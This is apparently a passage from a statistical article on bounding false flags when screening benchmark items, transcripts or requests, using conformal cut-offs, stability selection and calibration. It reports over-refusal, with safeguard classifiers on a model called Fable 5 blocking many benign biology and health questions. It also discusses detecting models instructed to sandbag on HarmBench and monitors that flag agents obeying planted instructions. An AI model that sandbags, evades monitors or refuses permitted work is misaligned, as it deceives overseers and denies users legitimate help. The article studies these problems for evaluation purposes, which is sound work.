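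The Neyman-Pearson rule's guarantee holds only at the one level the evaluator chose in advance. Procedures that compare p-values with several thresholds, including most of those that bound the share of false flags, need a guarantee that holds at every level at once. Bates and colleagues provide this by raising each conformal p-value slightly. At 95% confidence, one of their corrections raises the smallest possible p-value from 1/(n + 1) to about 6/n. The evaluator would then need about 60,000 clean items to reach a p-value of 0.0001, twice as many as under the Neyman-Pearson rule.

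### Fitting a curve to the tail

Few evaluators have 10,000 clean transcripts, let alone 60,000. Evaluators with fewer can fit a smooth curve to the highest clean scores and use it to estimate how often clean items would score even higher.

Biologists do something similar when they search databases of genes and proteins. For each match, a program such as BLAST reports an E-value, which is the average number of matches at least as good that chance alone would produce in a database of that size. An E-value is an expected number of false flags, so a biologist who accepts matches with an E-value of 1 or less is using a budget of γ = 1. The program can calculate very small E-values without scoring millions of unrelated sequences because it uses a mathematical theory of chance matches. For the simplest kind of alignment between random sequences, the probability of a high score falls off exponentially,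 so two constants are enough to describe the tail.

No such theory covers a misuse classifier or a language model's rating of a transcript, so the evaluator has to assume the shape of the curve. Suppose the evaluator fits an exponential curve to the top 50 scores from 1,000 clean items. On that curve, the cut-off for a false-positive rate of 0.0001 is far above most of the 50 scores. Now suppose the true tail is a little heavier and falls off as a power of the score (a generalised Pareto distribution with the same mean and a shape parameter of 0.2). Where the exponential curve predicts that 5 of the 1,000 items will score higher, the true average is 5.1, a difference nobody could detect with 1,000 items. But at the chosen cut-off the true false-positive rate is 0.00046, so a batch of 10,000 clean items produces 4.6 false flags on average instead of 1.

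Hennhöfer and colleagues include a more flexible curve in their software package, nonconform. This curve, a kernel density estimate, places a small smooth bump on each calibration score and adds the bumps together. It can give p-values below 1/(n + 1), but they stress that it is not conformal and has no finite-sample guarantee. Above the highest calibration score, the curve consists only of the outer edges of the nearest bumps, so the shape and width of the bumps largely determine the p-value there.

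When clean items are scarce and few false flags are allowed, fitting a curve to the clean items' scores may be the only way to set the cut-off. The expected number of false flags then depends on an assumption about the tail of that curve. Checking the assumption takes about as many clean items as setting the cut-off without a curve, which is more than the evaluator has.

### What happens with coarse scores

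A curve is little help when a screen can give only a few different scores. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, encountered this problem with language models that screen for malicious email. They assembled 39,935 public emails and used three screens. One was BERT, an older and smaller language model that they trained for the task. The other two were Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which they simply asked for the probability that an email was phishing. BERT gave 1,176 different scores, but Claude gave only 11 and GPT-4o only 10.

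They aimed for a false-positive rate of 1% and compared four ways of choosing the cut-off. Three used a validation set with 1,705 legitimate emails. One of these applied a cut-off to the raw scores, and the other two adjusted the scores before applying it. Temperature scaling divided the log-odds of every score by a constant, and isotonic regression passed the scores through a rising step function. The fourth method, the conformal rule, used a separate calibration set of 2,000 legitimate emails. They then measured the false-positive rate on 3,911 other legitimate emails.

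| Screen | Raw cut-off | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression | Conformal | Malicious emails caught, raw → conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 99.6% → 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% → 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% → 56.4% |

Only the conformal rule stayed below 1% for all three screens. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression made no difference for Claude and GPT-4o, because neither method can reverse the order of two emails or separate emails with the same score.

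Chance is unlikely to explain the 4% false-flag rate for Claude, which Bista and colleagues present as a failure of cut-offs chosen on a validation set. A cut-off with a true rate of 4% would flag about 68 of the 1,705 legitimate validation emails, whereas a 1% rate allows only 17. A likelier cause is the treatment of ties. If many emails share the score at the cut-off, flagging every score at or above it flags them all, while flagging only higher scores flags none of them, as the conformal rule always does. The experiment is therefore good evidence for handling ties cautiously, but weaker evidence that a raw cut-off would do worse if it handled ties the same way. With BERT, which has few ties, the raw cut-off also met the target.

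Leaving out whole groups can make a screen miss many of the items it should catch. GPT-4o's conformal cut-off was the same for every target from 0.1% to 1%, and it caught only 56% of the malicious emails. Bista and colleagues would reject GPT-4o as a screen at a 1% target for this reason. At a target of 0.1%, Claude caught 4% and BERT caught 97%. A budget of one expected false flag in 10,000 items requires a target of 0.01%, which is ten times stricter. At that level, with 2,000 calibration emails, none of the three screens could flag anything.

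CAISI's transcript screen could have the same problem. The average of three whole-number ratings from 1 to 10 can take only 28 values. If one of 9,999 honest transcripts received a 10 from all three reviewers, no transcript could score higher, and a conformal screen with γ = 1 would never flag anything.

One remedy is to break ties at random. An email that shares its score with a group of calibration emails gets a random place within the group, which keeps the p-value valid. With GPT-4o, this raised the share of malicious emails caught from 56% to 80%, at a false-positive rate of 1.1%, within sampling error of the target. But 17% of the decisions then depended on the random draw, and two draws disagreed on 7% of the emails. An evaluator would find it hard to defend an accusation of cheating that might disappear if the screen were run again.

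The other remedy is to obtain finer scores. Bista and colleagues ran GPT-4o with some randomness in its answers and averaged three runs per email. Averaging increased the number of different scores from 33 for a single random run to 105. At the same false-positive rate of 0.5%, the share of malicious emails caught rose from 29% to 73%.

The experiment is also a rough check on the Beta distribution. Bista and colleagues drew smaller calibration sets from the 2,000 emails and reran BERT at the 1% target. The false-positive rate averaged 0.6% at every size, but its standard deviation was 0.6 percentage points with 100 calibration emails, 0.3 with 500 and 0.2 with 1,000. The ratio of standard deviation to average was therefore about 1, 0.5 and 0.33. Under the Beta distribution it should be about 1/√k, which is 1, 0.45 and 0.32 for the corresponding k values of 1, 5 and 10.

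A 1% target still allows too many false flags for a reviewer with limited time. In a stream where 2% of emails are malicious, the conformal rule with BERT would wrongly flag 58 of every 10,000 emails, compared with 83 for the raw cut-off. A reviewer who can check only five false flags in that many emails would need a target about twenty times as strict.

### A cut-off from 171 models

Sometimes the evaluator can't collect more clean items because too few exist. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) screen for language models that sandbag, meaning that they deliberately behave differently when they detect a test. Each item is one model's full set of answers to 196 questions from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. A clean item is a set from a model that was answering normally, so the number of models limits the number of clean items.

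The screen relies on item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. It estimates each question's difficulty, how sharply each question separates strong models from weak ones, and each model's ability, which here means its tendency to refuse harmful requests. A statistic called l_z measures how well a model's pattern of answers fits its estimated ability. A model that fails easy questions and passes hard ones gets a low l_z, even if its total score looks normal. Low values are suspicious, so the calculations above apply with the direction reversed.

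Fonseca Rivera and colleagues flag a run when its l_z is −0.87 or lower, which is the 10th percentile of 171 genuine models. They describe the 10% as a policy choice about how many genuine models an auditor would re-examine needlessly. To test the screen, they instructed models to be as cautious as possible on all or part of the test. The screen flagged 28 of 31 runs in which the caution was limited to the model's weakest category of harm, and 29 of 30 in which a trigger phrase switched it on. It flagged only 11 of 31 runs in which the model was cautious throughout, because uniform caution looks like a different level of ability. These rates come from only 10 or 11 runs for each combination of prompt and type of caution. The models were also instructed to sandbag, and a model trained to evade the screen might be harder to catch.

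The 10% false-positive rate is uncertain. If the 171 models were independent draws from a population of models, a conformal rule at the 10% level would use the 17th lowest value, and the true false-positive rate would follow a Beta(17, 155) distribution. In one of every twenty such groups of 171, the true rate would be about 14% or more. The models are also not independent draws, since many are versions of one another. For example, 36 of the full collection of 192 come from Alibaba's Qwen family. The same collection also supplied the answers used to estimate question difficulty, so the 171 models may fit those estimates better than a new genuine model would, which would push the true rate above 10%.

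A conformal rule based on 171 models can't guarantee a false-positive rate below 1/172, or 0.6%. To guarantee that rate, it must flag only runs with a lower l_z than all 171 models. The lowest upper limit it can place on the rate with 95% confidence is 1.7%. Whether this is good enough depends on how many runs the auditor screens. On 10,000 clean runs, a rate of 1/172 would produce 58 false flags on average. On 20 clean runs, it would produce 0.12, while the 10% cut-off would produce about 2.

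## Flagging only items on which repeated runs agree

A conformal cut-off requires known clean items, and thousands of them if the expected number of false flags must be small. Stability selection, which requires none, runs the screen many times on random halves of the data and flags only the items that most runs select. A clean item that looks suspicious because of an accident in the data should usually not be selected when the data change, while a real target should still be selected.

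Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2009) developed the method in *Stability Selection* for problems such as finding the few genes, among thousands, that influence a trait. In one demonstration, they used measurements of 4,088 genes in 115 samples of a bacterium that produces vitamin B2. They shuffled the values of all but six genes, so any link between a shuffled gene and vitamin production was due to chance. The lasso, a regression method that keeps some variables and drops the rest, kept 14 shuffled genes when tuned in the usual way. With stability selection, at least four of the six unshuffled genes stood out clearly. When they also added randomness to the lasso itself, all six ranked above every shuffled gene.

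### What to resample

In that example the items are genes and the data are samples. For evaluation items, the data depend on the screen. The screen that Truong and colleagues built uses only the record of which models answered each question correctly, so the items are questions and the data are models. An evaluator could apply stability selection to it as follows:

1. Choose q, the number of questions to select in each run, and π, the share of runs that must agree.
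2. Split the models at random into two halves. On each half, recompute every question's score and select the q most suspect.
3. Repeat with new random splits. Fifty splits give 100 runs, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann consider enough.
4. Flag every question that at least a share π of the runs selected.

This costs almost nothing, because no model has to answer anything again.

There seems to be no published application of stability selection to benchmark questions or transcripts, so this recipe is inferred from work on genes and regression. The most similar studies resample models for other purposes. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) recomputes many statistics for finding faulty questions on 20 random subsamples of each benchmark, to test which statistics still work with only 50 respondents. It does not use agreement between the subsamples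 to decide which questions to flag.

*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) chooses five benchmarks whose scores predict the rest, then repeats the choice on random subsamples containing 80% of the models. On one collection of scores, the repeated choices shared few benchmarks with the original but predicted about equally well. Runs can therefore disagree because there are many good choices. For the same reason, a screen would miss faulty items if q, the number of items each run selects, were too small. If 200 questions are equally faulty and each run selects 20, each faulty question appears in only about a tenth of the runs, so the evaluator flags none of the 200. Hofner, Boccuto and Göker (2014), in *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations*, therefore advise making q large enough to include all the real effects.

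The method also requires many models. In simulations by Hofner and colleagues with 50 data points, or 25 in each half, stability selection found very few of the real effects. Truong and colleagues have 40 to 91 models per benchmark, so each half would contain only 20 to 45.

### Deriving the bound

Let p be the number of items and q the average number that a run selects. Suppose that a run selects any given clean item with probability at most q/p. The next part explains when this assumption holds.

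The two halves of a split contain different models, so if the models are independent draws from one population, the selections on the two halves are also independent. The probability that both halves select a given clean item is then at most (q/p)².

The evaluator flags items by their share of runs, so the proof has to connect that share to agreement between halves. Let Π be the share of runs that select the item, and D the share of splits in which both halves select it. A share 1 − Π of the runs miss the item. Each split contains two runs, so at most 2(1 − Π) of the splits contain a miss. Hence

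D ≥ 1 − 2(1 − Π) = 2Π − 1

An item that reaches Π ≥ π must therefore have D ≥ 2π − 1. The average of D is the probability that both halves select the item, so if π is above one half, Markov's inequality gives

P(flagged) ≤ P(D ≥ 2π − 1) ≤ (q/p)² / (2π − 1)

There are at most p clean items, and adding up over them gives the bound of Meinshausen and Bühlmann:

E[V] ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p)

With 1,000 items, 20 selected per run and π = 0.9, the expected number of false flags is at most 400/(0.8 × 1,000) = 0.5. With π = 0.6, it is at most 2. A single run that selects 20 items could produce nearly 20 false flags. Most of the improvement comes from squaring the 2% chance that one half selects an item, which gives a 0.04% chance that both halves select it. An evaluator who makes just one split and flags the items that both halves select can expect at most 1,000 × 0.0004 = 0.4 false flags.

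To work from a budget, the evaluator solves for q:

q = √(γ(2π − 1)p)

For 10,000 items, γ = 5 and π = 0.9, each run may select 200 items, or 2%, compared with the 0.05% that the Bonferroni rule allows. For γ = 1, each run may select only 89. Hofner and colleagues stress that the subsamples have to be halves, because two larger subsamples would overlap and the squaring would no longer be justified.

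### What the bound assumes about clean items

A clean item's chance of selection is at most q/p under two assumptions. The first is that the screen is no worse than guessing, meaning that it selects targets at least as readily as clean items. A run then selects at most q × m₀/p clean items on average, which is their proportional share. The second is that a run is equally likely to select any clean item. Dividing the share equally among the m₀ clean items gives each a chance of at most q/p. Meinshausen and Bühlmann assume exchangeability, as with calibration items, but this part of the proof uses only the equal chances.

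A screen that does worse than guessing would be useless anyway, but it is hard to guarantee that all clean items are equally likely to be selected. A sound statistics question in a benchmark that is otherwise about algebra may correlate poorly with the other questions whichever models the evaluator uses, in which case most runs will select it. Even modest differences raise the limit on false flags, because it depends on the average of the squared selection probabilities, which is larger than the square of their average. Suppose all 1,000 items are clean, and a run selects 950 of them with probability 1% each and the other 50 with probability 21% each. The average is still 20 per run, but with π = 0.9 the proof gives a limit of 2.9 false flags instead of 0.5.

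Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, avoid both assumptions by bounding the expected number of flagged items with low selection probability, rather than the expected number of false flags. An item's selection probability, s, is the probability that a single run selects it. They call it low if it is at most θ, which they usually set to q/p. The proof above shows that the method flags an item with probability at most s²/(2π − 1). For low-probability items s² is at most θs, and the sum of s over all items is q, so the expected number of these items flagged is at most θq/(2π − 1). When θ = q/p, this is the same bound as before, q²/((2π − 1)p). Shah and Samworth also run the screen on both halves of every split, as in the recipe above, so their bound holds for any number of splits, whereas the original proof covers an average over every possible half.

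In the example with 1,000 items, the guarantee is now that the flagged items include, on average, at most 0.5 items that a single run would select no more than 2% of the time. This limits flags that occur by chance, but it does not cover clean items that the screen selects often, such as the statistics question.

Hofner and colleagues think the difference hardly matters in practice. They argue that a variable is hard to think of as noise if it is so strongly correlated with real causes that runs select it more often than average. This is reasonable for genes, since a biologist may want to know about a gene closely tied to the cause of a disease, but it is less convincing for benchmarks. A question with a correct answer key is clean however often the screen selects it, and the reviewer spends the same ten minutes finding that out.

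### Tighter versions

The bound is often loose. Melikechi and Miller (2024), in *Integrated Path Stability Selection*, simulated data with 1,000 variables, 20 of them real. Stability selection usually made no false selections, even when the target allowed several, and it found relatively few of the real variables. The lasso with the usual tuning found about 14 of the 20, along with more than 50 false ones.

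Markov's inequality causes part of the slack, because it allows for the worst distribution of D, in which D is always either 0 or 2π − 1. Shah and Samworth get a tighter limit by assuming the distribution has a single peak. With 50 splits, 1,000 items and 20 selected per run, the limit falls from 0.5 to 0.17 at π = 0.9, and from 2 to 1.05 at π = 0.6. A stronger condition on the shape of the distribution, called r-concavity, lowers the limit further but requires a numerical calculation.

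These shape assumptions held up fairly well in simulations. Shah and Samworth found one setting in which the average for the r-concave version was 1.034, above its limit of 1. Hofner and colleagues found that the average exceeded the limit in 1.2% of their settings with the single-peak version and in 4% with the r-concave version.

Melikechi and Miller change the rule for flagging. The original method can run the screen at several levels of strictness and judge each item by the highest share of runs that select it at any level. Their integrated version converts each share x above one half into (2x − 1)² or (2x − 1)³, then averages over the levels. For a single level of strictness, with 1,000 items, 20 selected per run and 50 splits, the squared version limits the expected number of false flags to about 0.013 for items selected in at least 90% of runs, compared with 0.5 for the original method.

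The evaluator can therefore flag more items with the same target. In one simulated data set with 15 real variables and a target of one false positive, the original method found two real variables, the squared version found six, and the cubed version found eight, with one false positive. On gene measurements from 62 colon tissue samples, with a target of 0.5, the original method selected one gene and the cubed version selected 16, though nobody knows for certain how many of the 16 are right.

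The squared bound is better but needs a stronger assumption, that the probability of all four halves of two different splits selecting a given clean item is at most (q/p)⁴. This would follow if the two splits were independent, but they reuse the same models, so an item that looks odd in one split tends to look odd in the other. If a clean item's chance of selection is exactly q/p, any such tendency breaks the condition. The condition can still hold when targets take up many of the q places, because each clean item's chance is then well below q/p.

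### Asking the same judge again

An evaluator who screens transcripts with a language model might run the judge 100 times on each transcript and flag the transcripts that it selects at least 90 times. This resembles stability selection, except that there is nothing to split into halves. The judge, the prompt and the transcript are the same in every run, so the results vary only because the judge's answers are partly random.

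Suppose the judge selects 20 of 1,000 transcripts in each run. Five of the 20 are honest transcripts in which the agent repaired a broken test and openly said so, but the judge always mistakes this for tampering and selects all five in every run. With π = 0.9, the formula still gives a limit of 0.5 false flags, but the evaluator gets at least five. Raising π to 1 lowers the formula's limit to 0.4, but neither this nor adding more runs removes the five false flags.

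If the transcripts are regarded as fixed, the clean ones do not have equal chances of being selected, because the judge always selects the five that contain an honest repair and almost never selects most of the others. If the transcripts are regarded as random draws, every clean transcript has the same chance of containing an honest repair, about 0.005, but the runs are no longer independent, because a judge that mistakes a repair for tampering once will do so again. Two runs therefore both select a clean transcript with probability at least 0.005, rather than the 0.02² = 0.0004 that independence would give. Over 1,000 transcripts, the expected number of false flags is at least five.

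Errors that recur only some of the time also do damage. If ρ is the correlation between two runs' selections of the same clean item, the proof has to replace (q/p)² with (q/p)² + ρ(q/p)(1 − q/p). In the example with 1,000 items and π = 0.9, the limit changes as follows:

| Correlation between runs | Limit on expected false flags |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 |
| 0.25 | 6.6 |

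Using several different judges, as CAISI does with its three reviewer models, should help to the extent that they make different mistakes. If all three learned from similar text to treat any edit to a test as tampering, three votes are little better than one at avoiding that mistake.

Repeated queries remove random errors. If the judge wrongly selected each clean transcript 2% of the time by chance, practically none would reach 90 selections out of 100. Averaging three runs also gave Bista and colleagues finer scores and a better screen for malicious email. The false flags that remain are the judge's systematic mistakes, and an evaluator can't tell how many there are by counting votes. The evaluator can instead treat the average over the runs as a single score and use clean transcripts to set the cut-off. If those transcripts include honest repairs in the usual proportion, the cut-off will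 account for the judge's tendency to misread them.

The bound from Shah and Samworth holds for repeated queries to one judge, because the runs are independent once the transcripts are fixed. But it applies only to flagged transcripts that the judge rarely selects, so it does not cover the five honest repairs.

### Models with shared training

A screen based on models' answers does have data to resample. But many models are versions of one another, as in the collection that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used, so the two halves of the data may not be independent.

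In an extreme case, 90 models consist of nine families of ten near-copies each. A random half contains about five models from each family, so both halves amount to the same nine respondents. If those nine happen to give an odd pattern of answers to a sound question, the question looks suspicious in both halves of almost every split. Each run then selects nearly the same 20 of the 1,000 questions, and the evaluator flags nearly all of them. If ten of the 20 are sound, there are about ten false flags, while the formula still gives a limit of 0.5.

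A sensible precaution is to keep all the models in a family in the same half. The data points are then families, not models, and nine families leave only four or five in each half, which is very few for estimating correlations. Families can also resemble each other. Suppose a misconception is common in the text that all developers train on, and the stronger models have absorbed it while the weaker ones sometimes guess the right answer. Strong models will then do worse than weak ones on a question about it, so its answer key will look wrong in both halves, however the evaluator divides the families.

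Later theoretical work still requires independent data. *2D Stability Selection* (2026) extends Shah and Samworth's bound to any fixed set of items, but assumes that the data points are independent draws from one distribution.

### Simulations in which the bound failed

Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested the bound on two real genetic datasets, where the clean variables were unlikely to be exchangeable. They simulated the outcomes so they would know which variables mattered, and reported that the number of false selections stayed close to or below the intended limit. They give that limit as 2.5, but their formula gives 4 for the settings they describe, so they held the results to a stricter limit than the formula guarantees.

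Philipp, Lee and Xing (2017), in *Stability Selection for Structured Variable Selection*, found larger failures. They compared the ordinary lasso with two variants that use information about which variables belong together. The group lasso selects variables in predefined groups, here of four. The structured input-output lasso handles overlapping groups and several outcomes at once. Philipp and colleagues generated thousands of data sets of seven types, from independent variables to simulated human genomes, and set the bound to 1.

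| Selection method | Average false positives, all data sets | Lowest and highest average among the seven types |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.20 | 0.00 to 1.04 |
| Group lasso | 1.27 | 0.00 to 4.21 |
| Structured input-output lasso | 4.95 | 0.00 to 12.95 |

Philipp and colleagues blame unequal chances of selection. A clean variable is more likely to be selected if it shares a group with a real one or belongs to a larger group. The methods also treat variables that belong to two groups differently from those in only one. Increasing the weight of the group information made the bound less reliable. With the structured method, doubling the weight raised the average number of false positives from 4.95 to 5.64.

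With the structured method, lowering π slightly often raised the number of errors from 0 to 10 or 15, because a whole block of overlapping groups entered at once. The count stayed within the bound in roughly half of the data sets, and counts far above it in the others produced the high average.

Benchmarks often have this kind of structure. If a screen combines evidence from all the questions built on one template, a single faulty question can make the sound ones look suspicious in every run. The simulations show that the bound can be wrong by a factor of ten or more on some data while working well on other data. They concern regression, so they don't show how large the effect would be for a screen.

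*EqOD* (2026), which uses stability selection to recover physical equations from measurements, calculates a bound of 1.1 false terms but presents the formula as motivation, not as a guarantee. Its candidate terms are correlated, and it describes a rigorous bound for such data as an open problem. As evidence that its selections are sound, it cites the gap between how often runs select the true terms (more than 90% of the time) and the false ones (less than 30%). That check was possible because the true equations were known, whereas an evaluator has to read at least some of the flagged items to find out which are targets.

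## When clean calibration items differ from the items screened

Calibrating a cut-off on known clean items avoids the assumptions behind stability selection, but it works only if the clean items in the new batch score like the calibration items. The number of false flags can exceed the budget many times over if the new clean items tend to score higher. If they tend to score lower, the evaluator stays within budget but misses some targets.

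Suppose an evaluator calibrates a hazard screen on harmless everyday requests and gets a false-positive rate of 0.0001. One in 10,000 of these requests is a graduate-level biology question, and the screen flags all of those and nothing else. The evaluator then screens 10,000 harmless benchmark questions, of which 500 are graduate-level biology. The screen raises 500 false flags, although the budget allows only one. Collecting more everyday requests would not help, because the estimated rate for everyday requests was already correct.

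A low average rate can hide a much higher rate in a small group. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes an early version of an Anthropic document about safeguards on one topic, the development of advanced language models. Anthropic expected the safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent 0.1% of the traffic, the safeguards would affect around 30% of their requests.

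A shift in every score also changes the false-positive rate. If clean scores follow a normal distribution, and clean benchmark questions score one standard deviation higher than everyday requests, a cut-off with a 5% false-positive rate on everyday requests has a 26% rate on the benchmark, about five times as high. A cut-off with a 0.01% rate on everyday requests has a 0.33% rate on the benchmark, about 33 times as high. Such a shift therefore multiplies the false-positive rate most at the strict cut-offs that small budgets require.

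### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. In Anthropic's apps, flagged requests go to a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch). The API, which most evaluators use, refuses flagged requests unless the developer has switched on this fallback.

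At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes correct flags, so it is not a false-positive rate. It also counts sessions, which can contain many requests.

Several evaluators soon had fallback rates for their own material. Artificial Analysis found few fallbacks on GDPval-AA, a set of office tasks, and more on science questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives a rate for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a command-line coding test. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in The Batch newsletter, covers Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for agents, and GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions. Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues tried 500 questions from HealthSearchQA, a collection of health questions that ordinary people search for, in *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer-Health Questions in a Large Language Model*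 (2026).

| Material | Share flagged | Unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday use | under 5% | sessions | Anthropic |
| GDPval-AA | 2% | tasks | Artificial Analysis (2026) |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | about 8% | tasks | Artificial Analysis |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9% | questions | Artificial Analysis |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 20.9% | attempts | Anthropic |
| Agents' Last Exam | about 35% | tasks | *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* |
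| GPQA Diamond | at least 37.6% | questions | calculated from scores in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* |
| HealthSearchQA | 48.6% | questions | Adiniaev and colleagues |

The GPQA figure follows from two scores by Vals AI, a company that tests models. Its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 answered whatever Fable 5 refused, and that this fallback mattered most on four benchmarks, including GPQA. The GPQA score was 93.18% with the fallback and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures. The classifiers flagged at least 37.6% of the questions, because the difference between the two scores consists of flagged questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly. They flagged at most 44.4%, because Fable 5 itself answered the other 55.56%. Applying the 5% figure to GPQA would have predicted about ten flags, but there were at least 74.

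The 35% diversion rate for Agents' Last Exam is less certain. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives a pass rate of 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed alone, 17.6% on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. If the overall rate is an average over all the tasks, only about 15% of them were diverted. The three pass rates may cover different sets of tasks.

Flag rates differed widely even among the everyday questions in HealthSearchQA. The classifiers flagged 89% of the questions about cancer and 95% of those containing the word "survive", but none of the questions about treatment. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 90% of the questions that Fable 5 had passed to Opus 4.8, which suggests that most were harmless. But Adiniaev and colleagues took the first 500 questions in alphabetical order, so the sample probably contains too many questions with certain openings, and 48.6% may not be the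 rate for the whole collection.

### Whether the flags were false

Anthropic said at launch that it was deliberately blocking most biology and chemistry so that it could release the model soon. It later explained that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It did not claim that its biology classifier was precise, or offer its 5% figure as a forecast for benchmarks. Users of its apps still got answers to blocked questions from another highly capable model.

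Whether a blocked biology question is a false flag depends on what counts as clean. If the screen is meant to find all advanced biology and chemistry, most of the GPQA flags may be correct. In that case GPQA contains more targets than everyday traffic does, and its clean questions need not score any higher than clean everyday traffic. If the screen is meant to find questions whose answers would help someone cause harm, nearly all the flags are false, since an exam question is unlikely to help anyone make a weapon.

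Anthropic's statements seem to use both meanings of "false positive". In August, Anthropic described a "safety margin" of blocked requests that were very likely benign, and called them false positives. Yet Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists biology among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September. LatchBio, which tests models on biological data analysis, found that the later Fable 5.1 still refuses many biology tasks, including benign ones. Both can be true if Anthropic counts flags on research that could serve good or bad ends as correct. An evaluator who calibrates under one definition and counts false flags under the other can get a very different number from the one the bound allows.

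### When the classifier changes

Anthropic also changed the safeguards several times within three months. Two days after the release, it replaced the ones for language-model development. It later suspended access to the model, then relaunched it. Mercor, which runs the coding benchmark APEX-SWE, compared the two versions. The score fell from 69.67% to 50.33% on tasks that involve diagnosing faults from a running system's data, but only two points on integration tasks. Mercor attributed the lower score to added safeguards.

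In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it. The 85% drop in biology fallbacks was measured on Anthropic's own products, so, like the 5% figure, it is not a forecast for benchmarks. The change mainly helps with everyday health and educational questions, while many questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger fallbacks. The drop would therefore probably be smaller on a graduate biology benchmark.

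Rates also varied widely for Fable 5.1, released in September. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the fallback assisted on 23 of 267 Terminal-Bench tasks (9%) and 195 of 262 SRE Bench tasks (74%). In the same month, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the fallback accounted for about 4% of output tokens, which cannot be compared with the earlier 8% because that figure was a share of tasks.

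The evaluator has to set the cut-off again whenever the classifier changes, but may not notice the change if someone else maintains the classifier. In August the new biology classifier reached Anthropic's own platform before Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, so the same model name could come with different screens on different platforms. A sensible precaution is to rerun a fixed set of clean items on the same platform at regular intervals, and to recalibrate when their scores change.

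### Targets and missing items in the calibration set

Target items left in the calibration set do little harm to the bound. Adding items to a set never lowers its k-th highest score. If c of the n calibration items are targets, the cut-off is therefore at least as high as the n − c clean items would give on their own, and

E[V] ≤ m₀ × k/(n − c + 1)

If 100 of the 9,999 calibration items are targets and k = 5, the expected number of false flags on 9,900 clean items is at most 9,900 × 5/9,900 = 5, which is still within a budget of 5.

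The harm is missed targets. Suppose every target scores higher than every clean item, so a good cut-off would separate them perfectly. The fifth-highest calibration score now belongs to a target, and a new target outscores it only 5 times in 101, so the screen catches 5% of the targets. Even with ten stray targets in the calibration set, it catches only 45%.

Only the highest-scoring calibration items matter, so the evaluator can read down from the top score, discarding targets, until they have found five clean items. In this example, that means reading 105 items instead of 9,999.

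Discarding clean items is much more dangerous. People often build a calibration set from items that are easy to label and leave out doubtful ones, such as transcripts in which an agent honestly repairs a broken test. Those may be the clean items that score highest on the screen. If labellers set aside the highest-scoring 1% of clean items, a cut-off with a nominal false-flag rate of 0.0005 has a true rate of about 0.0105. On 10,000 clean items, the screen then raises about 105 false flags instead of 5. The remedy is to settle doubtful cases instead of dropping them. Adiniaev and colleagues did this when their two reviewers disagreed about whether Fable 5 had answered, sending all 26 disagreements to a third reviewer.

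The calibration items must also be of the same kind and length as the items screened. Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a run that starts with a harmless task description can still be flagged later. On most of LatchBio's benchmarks, more than half of Fable 5.1's refusals came after the analysis had begun, typically after four commands. A flag rate measured only on task descriptions would not include any of these refusals.

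### Calibrating on the same benchmark

The most direct remedy is to take the calibration items from the benchmark itself. The evaluator draws items at random, has people label them, and uses the clean ones to set the cut-off for the rest. Because the draw is random, these clean items are exchangeable with the clean items left in the benchmark, whatever the mix of subjects. For a benchmark of 10,000 items with 1% targets and γ = 5, this requires labelling about 1,680 items, which takes 280 hours at ten minutes each.

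This limits the expected total, but one subject could still account for most of it. To give every subject a share in proportion to its size, the evaluator must calibrate each one separately, which takes at least m/γ − 1 = 1,999 clean items per subject. With ten subjects of 1,000 items each, none has that many. The evaluator could accept a larger budget of false flags or take clean questions on the same subject from another exam, but those questions may differ in difficulty or style.

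Calibration within one benchmark can also fail if the new items come from different tasks. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, audited monitors that read a language model's internal activations to detect or predict events such as high-stakes requests and unsafe actions. In each of four settings, Gao set cut-offs on one part of the data and tested them on another, so the audit measures transfer only within settings. The rule for setting cut-offs allowed a 5% chance that an unlucky calibration set would lead to too high a false-flag rate.

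| What the monitor looks for | Clean calibration cases | False alarms at a 5% limit | False alarms at a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 69 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Requests the model will refuse | 372 | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Agents that will obey a planted instruction (AgentDojo) | 100 | 0% | 18.7% |
| Browser agents that will fail a task | 23 | no cut-off | no cut-off |

Five of the six cut-offs stayed within their false-alarm limits. The exception, on AgentDojo, raised false alarms on 14 of 75 clean cases (18.7%), and two other monitors reached false-alarm rates of 20.0%. Gao calculates that if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, 14 or more false alarms would occur only 0.17% of the time. This calculation assumes that the cases are independent. If cases built on the same task tend to behave alike, chance is a more plausible explanation than that figure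 suggests. The likelier cause is that the calibration and test cases used different tasks, although they shared a benchmark, a model and a type of attack.

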